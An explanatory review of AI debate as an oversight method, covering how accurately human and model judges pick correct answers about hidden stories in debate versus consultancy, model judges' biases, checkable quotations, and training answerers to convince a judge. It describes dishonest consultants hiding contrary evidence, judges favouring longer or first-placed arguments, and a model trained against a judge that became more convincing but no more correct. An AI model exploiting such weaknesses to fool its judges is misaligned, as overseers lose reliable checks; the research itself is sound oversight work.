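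Khan and colleagues' judges were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and tended to be underconfident. In the debates without questions from the judge, the researchers set aside every judgement with a confidence below 75%. Judges were right on 94% of the remaining questions, which made up 65% of the total. Overall accuracy was 88%, so they must have been right on roughly 77% of the questions set aside. A company could use this calibration to accept the confident judgements and pay someone to read the documents for the others, although one in seventeen of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

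Combining several people's judgements also helps. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements per debate question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also raised accuracy in consultancy, but not to the level of debate.

### Why did debate start to work?

| | Access to the story | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | excerpts only, then with arguments | 72–74%, then 68–72% |
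| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | excerpts only, then with arguments | 81%, then 78% (excluding abstentions) |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | alone, then with an assistant | 49%, then 77% (four options) |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | none | consultancy, then debate | 74%, then 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | none | consultancy, then debate | 78%, then 88% |

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the best excerpts from both sides, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two experts are better than one. Parrish and colleagues never tested a single expert, and neither of the later teams tested human judges on excerpts without arguments. Judges in the successful debates might therefore have done nearly as well with only the two sides' quotations. In a survey answered by 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said that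 they relied mostly on quotations.

Judges who heard a debate but never saw the story were more accurate than judges who had arguments, excerpts and five minutes with the story. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the teams chose their questions differently. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some of their questions were matters of interpretation on which both answers were defensible. The later teams' stricter selection should have removed many of those, so better questions may account for some of the improvement.

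Verified quotes can't explain the change, because the unsuccessful experiments had them too. Parrish and colleagues' writers chose their excerpts by highlighting text in the story, so every excerpt was genuine. Judges could even click on an excerpt to read the text around it, which they can't do with a verified quote when the story is hidden. Verification may still be necessary for debate to work, but none of these teams removed it for human judges, and Khan and colleagues removed it only for model judges.

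More rounds of debate don't seem to make judges more accurate. Parrish and colleagues' judges did no better after the rebuttals than before. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, when models were trained to debate, model judges did equally well after one turn and after two. Michael and colleagues argue that a debater who might always face another round has a reason not to lie. But Khan and colleagues' debaters knew they had exactly three rounds, and the judges still reached 88% accuracy. Pashkov's case shows that later rounds can correct a judge whom the opening arguments have misled. We don't know how often this happens, because none of these experiments varied the number of rounds for human judges who couldn't see the story.

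Better debaters probably explain part of the difference between the studies' results. Khan and colleagues ran a separate trial with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and human judges were less accurate than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models. That trial used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Debating skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. In their first trial, Khan and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 much like the one in Michael and colleagues' experiment and had not yet started selecting the most convincing arguments. Debate accuracy was already at least 86%, compared with 78% for Michael and colleagues, so the prompts, the questions or the judges must have caused that gap. These results also don't show whether Parrish and colleagues' judges would have done better with arguments from university debaters.

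**Hiding the story** is the explanation that I'd expect to matter most for the contrast between help and no help. (The words "I'd expect" are an inference from the designs, as nobody has tested it.)

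## How accurate are model judges that cannot see the text?

Khan and colleagues gave each human judge 47 questions, and the judges took four weeks to answer them. Training a language model can take many thousands of judgements, so training with debate will probably require another model to do most of the judging. The team therefore also tested language models as judges on the same hidden stories.

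In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo was both the expert and the judge. The experts again submitted the most convincing of 16 drafts. The shares in the last column follow from the formula given earlier.

| What the judge had | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 0% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 13% |
| Debate | 76% | 62% |
| Full text | 92.5% | 100% |

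Without the story, GPT-4 Turbo scored 48%, about what guessing between two answers would give, so the score is no sign that it remembered the stories from its training. With the story, it could answer most of the questions. Debate raised its score to 76%, closing well over half of the gap between those two conditions, while consultancy left it barely above chance at 54%. People scored 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy, which is 12 and 24 points higher than the model.

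This comparison covers only 47 questions, the number the human judges could manage. Each question is worth about two percentage points, and chance alone could easily move a figure like 76% by six points in either direction.

### More questions and weaker judges

Khan and colleagues repeated the test on 400 questions with four judges: GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the arguments, and every judge read the same transcripts, so any difference in accuracy between judges comes from the judging. All four did better in debate than in consultancy. The team reports that debate recovered 60% of the gap, close to the figure for the small set.

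Stronger models were clearly better judges of debates, and GPT-4 Turbo was the best. In consultancy, the choice of judge made little difference.

A tournament also gave the same ranking. Twenty versions of four models debated each other, and GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judged the same debates. The team converted the results into *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A 100-point lead, for example, predicts winning about 64% of the time. The debaters' ratings covered a wider range when GPT-4 Turbo judged than when either of the other models did.

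A judge that picked winners at random would give every debater roughly the same rating, so a wide spread of ratings suggests that the judge is responding to something in the arguments. A judge that always chose the longer argument, even if that argument was wrong, would also produce a wide spread. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the most accurate of the three judges at every level of debating skill, so it was presumably responding to better arguments.

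When GPT-4 Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds, accuracy fell for every judge that read the resulting transcripts. Questions from human judges had made no difference to accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo may have asked poor questions, or the answers may have given the dishonest debater another chance to mislead.

### Why a better judge gained so little in consultancy

Consultancy accuracy depends on how differently a judge treats honest and dishonest consultants. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of the correct answers that consultants defend and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Half of the consultants are wrong, so

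accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

A judge that believes honest and dishonest consultants equally often scores 50%, so more suspicion helps only if it falls mostly on the dishonest ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 54%, which means it accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The human judges, who scored 78%, accepted correct answers 56 points more often than wrong ones.

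The example of Venn's beacon shows why reading skill may not help a judge in a consultancy. A consultant arguing for the hidden ore doesn't mention the coffee, and an excellent reader has no more reason than a poor one to suspect it. In a debate, the opponent can quote the sentence about the coffee, and a better reader is more likely to notice that it removes the best evidence for the ore.

The human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues read every case that a person got wrong. In 74% of the consultancies that were misjudged, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Often the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to support the answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. If a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

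Missing evidence can't fully explain GPT-4 Turbo's lower accuracy, because human judges lacked the same evidence and still did much better. Many consultancies must have contained signs of dishonesty that the model judge missed or gave too little weight.

The share of the gap that consultancy recovered even fell as the judges improved, partly because stronger judges gain more from seeing the full text, which widens the gap. Suppose two judges both score 50% with no help and 54% in consultancy. If the weaker judge would score 70% with the full text and the stronger one 90%, the same four points are a fifth of the weaker judge's gap and a tenth of the stronger judge's.

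*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* later found similar credulity in other models, although its judges assessed claims about Covid and climate change rather than about a hidden story. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both did better with a consultant who was right and much worse with one who was wrong. Debate prevented some of that decline.

### What model judges get wrong

**Model judges prefer longer arguments.** Khan and colleagues began to suspect this after they had a second model criticise each draft and the debater rewrite it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer. To test the effect of length, the team ran a tournament on 291 questions with six debaters, three copies of Claude 2.1 and three of GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, ratings rose with length.

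A debater with 300 words has room for more evidence than one with 100, so the tournament doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of content. But the team reports that judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. This preference does little harm when two copies of one model debate under the same word limit, because both sides benefit equally. It would matter more if training taught one side to write as much as the rules allow.

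**Model judges prefer an answer because of its position.** When the team swapped the two answers and their arguments, GPT-3.5 Turbo often changed its verdict. It had the strongest position preference in every format. GPT-4 Turbo's preference was much weaker and about the same as people's. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions, always chose answer A.

Speaking order may be a bigger problem when debaters take turns. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, who spoke first affected the model judges' accuracy, though less for climate claims. Speaking order also affected human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Judging debates about detective stories they hadn't read, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

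**Model judges are too sure of their verdicts.** Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcripts that the human judges had seen. They measured the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B as its next token, and treated the higher one as its confidence. The model was overconfident in every format, while people tended to be underconfident in debates.

If a judge changes its verdict when the answers in a debate trade places, it was presumably unsure, and its confidence should be near 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's average confidence was indeed lower in such cases, but in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident even though the swap reversed its decision.

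Suppose the judge is 98% sure that Venn is protecting the ship when that is answer A, but 98% sure that she is hiding ore when the answers are swapped. One verdict must be wrong, and a supervisor can tell this without reading the story. The supervisor could send every reversed verdict to a person for review. This check would miss any debate in which the judge confidently makes the same mistake in both orders.

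Overconfidence also makes it less useful to accept only a model's confident judgements and check the rest by hand, a strategy that worked well with human judges. When Khan and colleagues kept only GPT-4 Turbo's most confident verdicts, debate still beat consultancy, but accuracy remained disappointing, especially in consultancy. The model was better calibrated on debates in which a person had asked questions. The researchers suspect that it picked up hints from those questions, since people often wrote things like "I'm leaning towards A".

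**Model judges sometimes give weight to quotations that the program has marked as unverified.** Khan and colleagues found that they did this even though their instructions said not to trust such quotations. In Venn's case, a judge might accept "I shut off the beacon to keep the company out" as a confession, although the label shows that the program couldn't find the line in the story. The team calls this sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever someone tells it, and reworded the instructions to reduce it.

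More recent models can also accept claims that they should check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debater and judge on code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. In two pairs, debate didn't help the judge. Once a critic joined the discussion, these judges were much less likely to check the proposed solution, and they summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony instead of testing whether it was true.

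Khan and colleagues also checked whether judges prefer text written by their own model, a bias other researchers had reported. Changing the judge altered the order of some debaters in the tournament, but there was no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model.

### Longer debates

Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds of debate on the 400 questions. Model judges did best after one or two, even though more rounds give the honest debater more chances to correct a false claim. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy then stayed high, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

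Khan and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't reason well about a long exchange. At 150 words per argument, a six-round debate can run to 1,800 words, and the decisive quotation may be in the middle. They also think the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, partly because the honest one often fails to find the best quotations.

Another of their measurements complicates this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo scored the drafts from which each debater's argument was chosen, and in later rounds it gave the dishonest debater's drafts lower scores and the honest debater's drafts higher ones. With a strong judge, later rounds seem to favour the honest debater slightly, but not enough to make the judge's final verdicts more accurate. The dishonest debater's growing advantage may be limited to weaker judges.

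Extra rounds did improve the judge's accuracy in consultancy. Consultants became less persuasive as the questions continued, whether they were right or wrong. By the formula above, wrong consultants must have lost persuasiveness faster than right ones. Khan and colleagues think asking more questions makes the judge less likely to agree with the consultant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that removing the rebuttals, which left only the proposed solution and the critic's first objection, made no measurable difference to the judges. Rebuttals might still matter during training, because a debater that faces replies may learn to avoid lies that are easy to expose, but the study didn't test this.

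### Attempts to improve the judge

Asking the same judge several times can reduce its errors. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write out its reasoning at a fairly high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy in debate by about 4 percentage points, which the team describes as 19% fewer errors, and further votes added nothing. If 4 points are 19% of the errors, the judge was wrong about 21% of the time with a single vote, so its accuracy on the 400 questions was roughly 79%. The 76% from the small set therefore wasn't a lucky result.

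Voting removes mistakes that vary from one reading to the next, but not those a judge makes every time. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, which suggests that dishonest consultants misled GPT-4 Turbo quite consistently.

Using panels of model judges may not improve accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three to seven model judges on debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. In some panels the judges voted independently, and in others they discussed the debate first. None of the arrangements significantly improved the models' accuracy, although weighted voting helped people.

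The discussions sometimes made correct judges change their minds. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

Khan and colleagues also tried showing the judge a few solved examples before the debate. They took these from the human debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment and labelled each with the correct letter. Two to four examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. Using more than four brought no further improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less accurate as the team added examples. Debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better as examples than a random selection, though the team had expected them to be more instructive.

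Voting and examples may correct the same mistakes, so adding their gains of 4 and 6 points does not show that GPT-4 Turbo could reach 86%.

The last remedy was *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a particular task. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from the same human debates. Training it to give only the correct letter raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1 when given no examples, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy. Khan and colleagues believe that copying people's reasoning kept the model from learning to reason effectively itself. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already a weak judge, so a stronger model might respond differently.

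Solved examples and fine-tuning both require debates with known answers. A supervisor could collect these from questions somebody has already settled, but a judge that improves on debates about science-fiction stories may not improve on debates about supplier contracts.

### Results with newer models

The judge models in Khan et al. are all several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a replication of their hidden-passage test with the leading models of 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, still relies on Michael et al. and Khan et al. when it discusses the benefits of debate over a hidden passage. Two experiments from 2025 come closest to a replication.

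Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested 13 models as debaters and judges, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One test used 20 QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. They compared each model's rating as a judge with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Models with higher Arena ratings were better judges, but debaters' ratings hardly changed with Arena rating.

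This supports Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger models judge debates better, using many more models. However, twenty questions is a very small sample, and a rating only measures a judge relative to the other players, so we can't tell from it whether any of these judges would beat 76%.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also held debates about QuALITY stories hidden from the judges. Their debaters and judges were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know how well debating strategies work on new questions, so their tables give the difference between accuracy on the questions used to develop a strategy and accuracy on new ones. They show the judges' accuracy itself only as points on a chart.

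Even an exact figure from this experiment would be hard to compare with Khan and colleagues' results. Reedi and colleagues' judges had to answer with a single digit, with no written reasoning, and their instructions didn't mention verified quotes. The wrong answer was the next option in the dataset's list, which may be easier to reject than the best distractor. The debates were also shorter, with a limit of 600 words.

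Carro and colleagues tested much more recent judges, but their debates had no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement about each topic, and the judges answered before and after the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, which removed more than a third of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

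These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly. A model that starts at 85% can gain only 15 points, and a persuasive false argument can make it abandon a correct answer. In the hidden-story test, GPT-4 Turbo started at 48%, so it had almost no prior knowledge for a false argument to override. Neither Claude Sonnet 4's result nor GPT-5.2's 90.4% therefore shows how well that model would do with a hidden story.

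A current model would probably judge hidden-story debates with more than 76% accuracy, since better models were better judges in both experiments that compared them. But even a better judge can't use evidence that the debaters leave out of the transcript. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so further progress also depends on better debaters. Accuracy in consultancy is harder to predict, because it hardly rose across judges from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo.

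A new test would also need a new naive baseline, because QuALITY has been public since 2021 and a recent model may have seen its questions and answers during training.

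## How much depends on checkable quotations?

Verifying a quote shows that the words occur in the text, but other passages may still contradict them. A consultant arguing that Venn was hiding ore could add five more genuine quotes about ore, secrecy and the company, and the judge could check them all without learning about the coffee.

One passage is enough to show that a story contains some support for an answer, but showing that nothing in the story counts against the answer requires reading all of it, which the judge can't do.

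### Searching for one passage

Suppose a single short passage refutes an answer. An opponent who has read the story and remembers the passage can quote it, but a judge who reads a random sample of the story would probably miss it. Under the rules Michael and colleagues used, the two debaters can together quote 500 characters per round, or 1.8% of an average story. A random sample of that length would include the passage about 1.8% of the time, and three rounds of sampling would raise the chance to about 5%. Even if ten such passages were scattered through the story, one round would turn up at least one of them only about 17% of the time.

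The opponent's advantage grows with the length of the text. If the manager's thousand pages of contracts have 3,000 characters each, a random 500-character passage would include a particular clause about once in 6,000 tries. The opponent has more to read in a longer text, but the quotation the manager needs to see stays the same length.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives similar odds for an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and one conflict, that is half a percent. But these odds hold whatever the model defending the schedule says, whereas a judge in a debate depends on the opponent's skill.

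### What the opponent has to do

Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the second expert doing this search. As in their holiday example, the judge follows a single line of argument and has to check only the statement on which the two experts finally disagree. An expert can win by exposing one flaw, even if they leave the opponent's other points unanswered, which would lose them marks in competitive debating.

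Often the judge doesn't need to check even that statement. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two players see a photo of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photo. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. An opponent's silence works the same way in a debate about a story. It is the closest a judge can get to evidence that no refuting passage exists, because the opponent has the whole text and every reason to find one.

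Quotation figures from Michael and colleagues' human experiments fit this account. Consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates, yet they were less accurate in consultancies, where the consultant had no opponent.

The argument depends on several assumptions, some of which the story experiments meet by design. The quoted words must be genuine, which the software checks. The two experts must be about equally skilled, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that the other can't refute. They must also commit to their answers in advance. In Irving and colleagues' six-pixel digit game, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name one false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could win with any false digit.

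The honest expert must also be able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory lets the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do for a large problem. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. An honest expert can reread a short story, but finding the right passage in a thousand pages of contracts may be the hardest part of the job.

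Judges have to treat an exposed flaw as decisive. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes one moving point and one weak one, and the opponent refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell their judges to punish every lie as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes too. Their judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

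Some answers depend on many passages. The case for a character's motive may rest on a dozen small hints, and refuting one of them does little to settle the question. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters say how much weight they put on each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak hint only if the debater has overstated its weight. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

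Other answers depend on something missing from the text. In the digit game, most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because agents could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. When the digit was a 5, the honest agent could not rule out an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Quotations have the same limitation. If the correct answer were that Venn never told anyone about the crack, no excerpt could show it.

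### Quotations without arguments

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) tested what judges can do with excerpts alone. Their experts were models that could only select sentences from a passage, and each was assigned an answer to support. In the simplest version, the expert tried every sentence on a judge model and kept the one that most raised the judge's probability for that answer. Other versions learned to predict which sentence would have this effect. The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students.

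In one DREAM passage, two people chat about how the world might change in the next fifty years, and the question asks what they are talking about. The correct answer is possible changes in the future, and the other options are computers in the future and people's imagination. For each of the three options, the model found a genuine sentence from the passage that made the same judge more than 99% sure of that option.

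People were harder to mislead, but a single sentence still swayed them. On the RACE questions, which have four options, people with no passage chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time. When they saw one sentence from the passage that the best model had selected to support that answer, they chose it 74.6% of the time. When the model selected a sentence to support a wrong answer, the share choosing that answer rose from 15.8% to 31.1%. Sentences selected by people had almost the same effects. On DREAM, the same model's selections raised the share choosing the correct answer by 34 percentage points, but the share choosing a wrong one by only 8. Genuine quotations therefore helped correct answers more than wrong ones in both collections, though the difference was much less clear in RACE.

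Perez and colleagues then had the models for all the answers compete by choosing sentences, and showed people the combined selection, which was about a fifth of the passage.

| What people saw | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences worded most like the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences from competing models (best method) | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
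| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Measured by performance gap recovered, the best competing models closed about 69% of the gap on RACE and 81% on DREAM. Most of this came from seeing relevant sentences, regardless of who chose them. Choosing sentences by how well they matched the question's wording, with no competition, did nearly as well as the best competing models and better than some of the others. Each collection had only 100 questions, so the differences of four or five points could be luck. The passages were also short, averaging 18 sentences in RACE and 12 in DREAM. QuALITY's question writers tried to defeat quick word searches, so matching by wording would probably do worse there.

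Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately on the QuALITY stories. GPT-4 Turbo was again both the expert and the judge. The experts could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, by a wide margin, followed by both together and then arguments alone. The order was the same in debate and consultancy.

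Khan and colleagues explain that an expert with the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words. Venn's case suggests how. A dishonest expert who can only quote has to find lines that seem to be about ore, although Venn is thinking about a damaged pad. In prose, the expert can claim that "it" means the ore, that ships had used the pad for years, or that Venn had been planning this for weeks. The honest expert gains less from prose, because much of the evidence for the correct answer is already in the text.

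GPT-4 Turbo could therefore do better with these experts than the 76% accuracy reported for debate. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because arguments are more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. People might also find bare quotations harder to use than the model did. In the debate about Eddie and the isotopes, the opponent needed prose to explain that the genuine lines came from a later conversation. However, the human judges in Parrish and colleagues' study, who had some access to the story, also gained from excerpts but not from the arguments added to them.

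Khan and colleagues analysed the transcripts from their tournament models and found that stronger debaters used longer quotations, and that more of their quotations passed the check. GPT-4 Turbo had a notably low share of unverified quotations. Claude models quoted most often, but in shorter pieces. Weaker debaters more often repeated themselves or used fake quotations, which the team defined as quotations of more than seven words that resembled nothing in the story.

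GPT-4 Turbo probably also reasoned and wrote better, so this doesn't prove that better quoting made the debaters stronger. But Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. Their GPT-4 debaters together supplied 127 characters of new quotation per round, about a third as much as the human debaters, and judges rated their evidence lower. Longer quotations may also be harder to misuse, because they include more of the context. For example, the judge would have seen the coffee if the dishonest debater had quoted one more sentence before Venn's outburst.

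### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues (using human experts) and Khan and colleagues (using model experts) both reviewed the cases in which people chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes. The table gives the main causes as percentages of the wrong verdicts in each format. One verdict can have several causes.

| Cause | Human experts, consultancy | Human experts, debate | Model experts, consultancy | Model experts, debate |
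|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Honest expert used the evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | – | 21 | – | 26 |
| Judge missed or misread something | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Intuition misled the judge | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 4 | 8 | – | – |
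| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | – | – | 5 | 26 |

In consultancy, the main problem was evidence that the judge never saw. Michael and colleagues found that careful questioning sometimes made the consultant reveal it, but they expect this to become harder with larger bodies of evidence or more skilful experts. Unseen evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about one in seven of all their consultancies and one in six of Khan and colleagues'. Only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has a reason to hide such evidence, so the risk with a dishonest consultant was roughly twice these overall rates.

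The most common problem in debate was that honest experts used the available evidence poorly. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest debater had left out a line in the story that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Some debaters repeated an earlier quotation instead of introducing a new one. So the opponent in the sampling example doesn't always find the decisive passage. Poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in 7% to 8% of all debates in both experiments, calculated by multiplying the error rates by the shares in the table.

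The missed evidence was probably harder to find than these figures suggest, because the researchers already knew the correct answer when they read the texts. They also examined only wrong verdicts. Honest debaters may have overlooked good evidence just as often in debates they won, and if so, the omissions would explain less than the table suggests. Michael and colleagues' percentages come from about two dozen wrong verdicts per format, so 46% is roughly eleven debates.

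A third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came after the judge stopped too early. In 25% of wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after the opening round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. In both cases, the judge had seen genuine quotations, but the opponent had no chance to show what the quotations left out. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the opening and after any change of sides. Khan and colleagues' debates always ran for three rounds, so their judges could not stop early.

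Better debaters might not solve the problem in the last row of the table, because some questions may have no short passage that shows the correct answer. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, reaching it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

### A supported answer can still be false

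Outside these experiments, quotations can also mislead because the document itself may be wrong. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained to answer questions using pages from Google Search. It gave a quotation as evidence for each answer, and the software could restrict its output so that every quotation was exact.

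People rated an answer *plausible* if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's best answers met both conditions 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. When the team paired correct answers with random sentences from the right Wikipedia article, only 3.5% passed, so the raters didn't accept just any quotation.

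Quoting sources did not make GopherCite more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Menick and colleagues explain that an answer can be rated "supported" because a document says it, even if the answer is false. For example, a page about a fictional world can fully support a false claim about the real one. They also found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence from authoritative sources.

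The training couldn't easily correct this. The reward model received the question, the answer and the chosen quotation but not the rest of the document, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as a user. If the next paragraph of the page retracted the quoted claim, neither the reward model nor the user would have that information. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its reward score was low. On the factual questions, this raised the share of good answers to about 90% of those it attempted. But the score predicted whether people would find an answer well supported, so it couldn't reliably identify false answers that seemed well supported.

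Tests with stories leave out half of this problem, which is whether the source itself can be trusted. Whatever the story says about Venn is true of Venn, so a judge can be wrong only about what the whole text says. The manager is in nearly the same position, because her contracts largely determine what her suppliers may do. But a patient who asks whether a drug is safe also needs to know whether the quoted study is reliable. Menick and colleagues suggest that debate might help stop models from choosing misleading quotations, and list the trustworthiness of sources as a separate problem.

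### When there is no text to quote

Khan and colleagues concede that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, if a liar invented a rival story, the opponent could tell the judge it was made up, but the liar could say the same about the opponent's account. The judge would have to choose the account that sounded better. Their test with arguments alone came close to this situation and gave the lowest accuracy of the three versions.

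They expect other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. A debate about a scientific question could quote published papers, but the relevant literature is far larger than a story of 8,000 tokens. They leave open how well debate would work with that much evidence. A web address, which some debate experiments use, is a weaker substitute for a quotation because it leaves the user to do the checking, as Menick and colleagues say of an earlier system that gave only links.

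Zhang and colleagues suggest two checks that don't require an honest opponent. One is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. This settles whether the formal statement is true, but that statement may not match the original claim in words.

The other is a randomised test, such as Freivalds' check of a matrix product. To test whether multiplying matrices A and B gives C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A and B. If C is wrong anywhere, at least half of the possible columns reveal the error, so the chance that five independent checks all miss it is at most 1 in 32.

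Random checks work well here because a single wrong entry affects at least half of the possible tests. But a conflict in a conference schedule may affect only one test in 200, and a refuting passage in a story is just as easy to miss. In those cases, someone who knows where to look helps much more than a random sample.

Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may have knowledge from their training that they can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. An expert that relies on such knowledge has no quotation for the judge to check.

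## What happens when answerers are optimised to convince the judge?

A judge may catch most of an ordinary model's mistakes and still miss the mistakes of a model trained to win its approval. The judge's accuracy before the model is trained this way is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an extreme case from school mathematics. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, using the verdicts of a model judge without an answer key as the reward. On 1,319 test problems, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong solutions before training and 91% afterwards. By the earlier consultancy formula, the judge's accuracy on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions would have fallen from about 66% to 53%.

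Switching to another judge wouldn't have solved the problem. After the first round of training, judges from three model families all accepted the model's new answer in 255 cases where at least one of them had not accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

In a debate, the opponent gains by exposing answers like these. But the opponent is also learning to convince the judge, so optimisation could make the verdicts better or worse.

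### Win rates and ratings

Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by its *win rate*, the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping answers, and the win rate is averaged over the two debates. It uses only the judge's verdicts, so a developer can calculate it even when nobody knows the correct answers.

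In the tournament described earlier, Elo ratings let the team compare debaters that never met. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's expected win rate is

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

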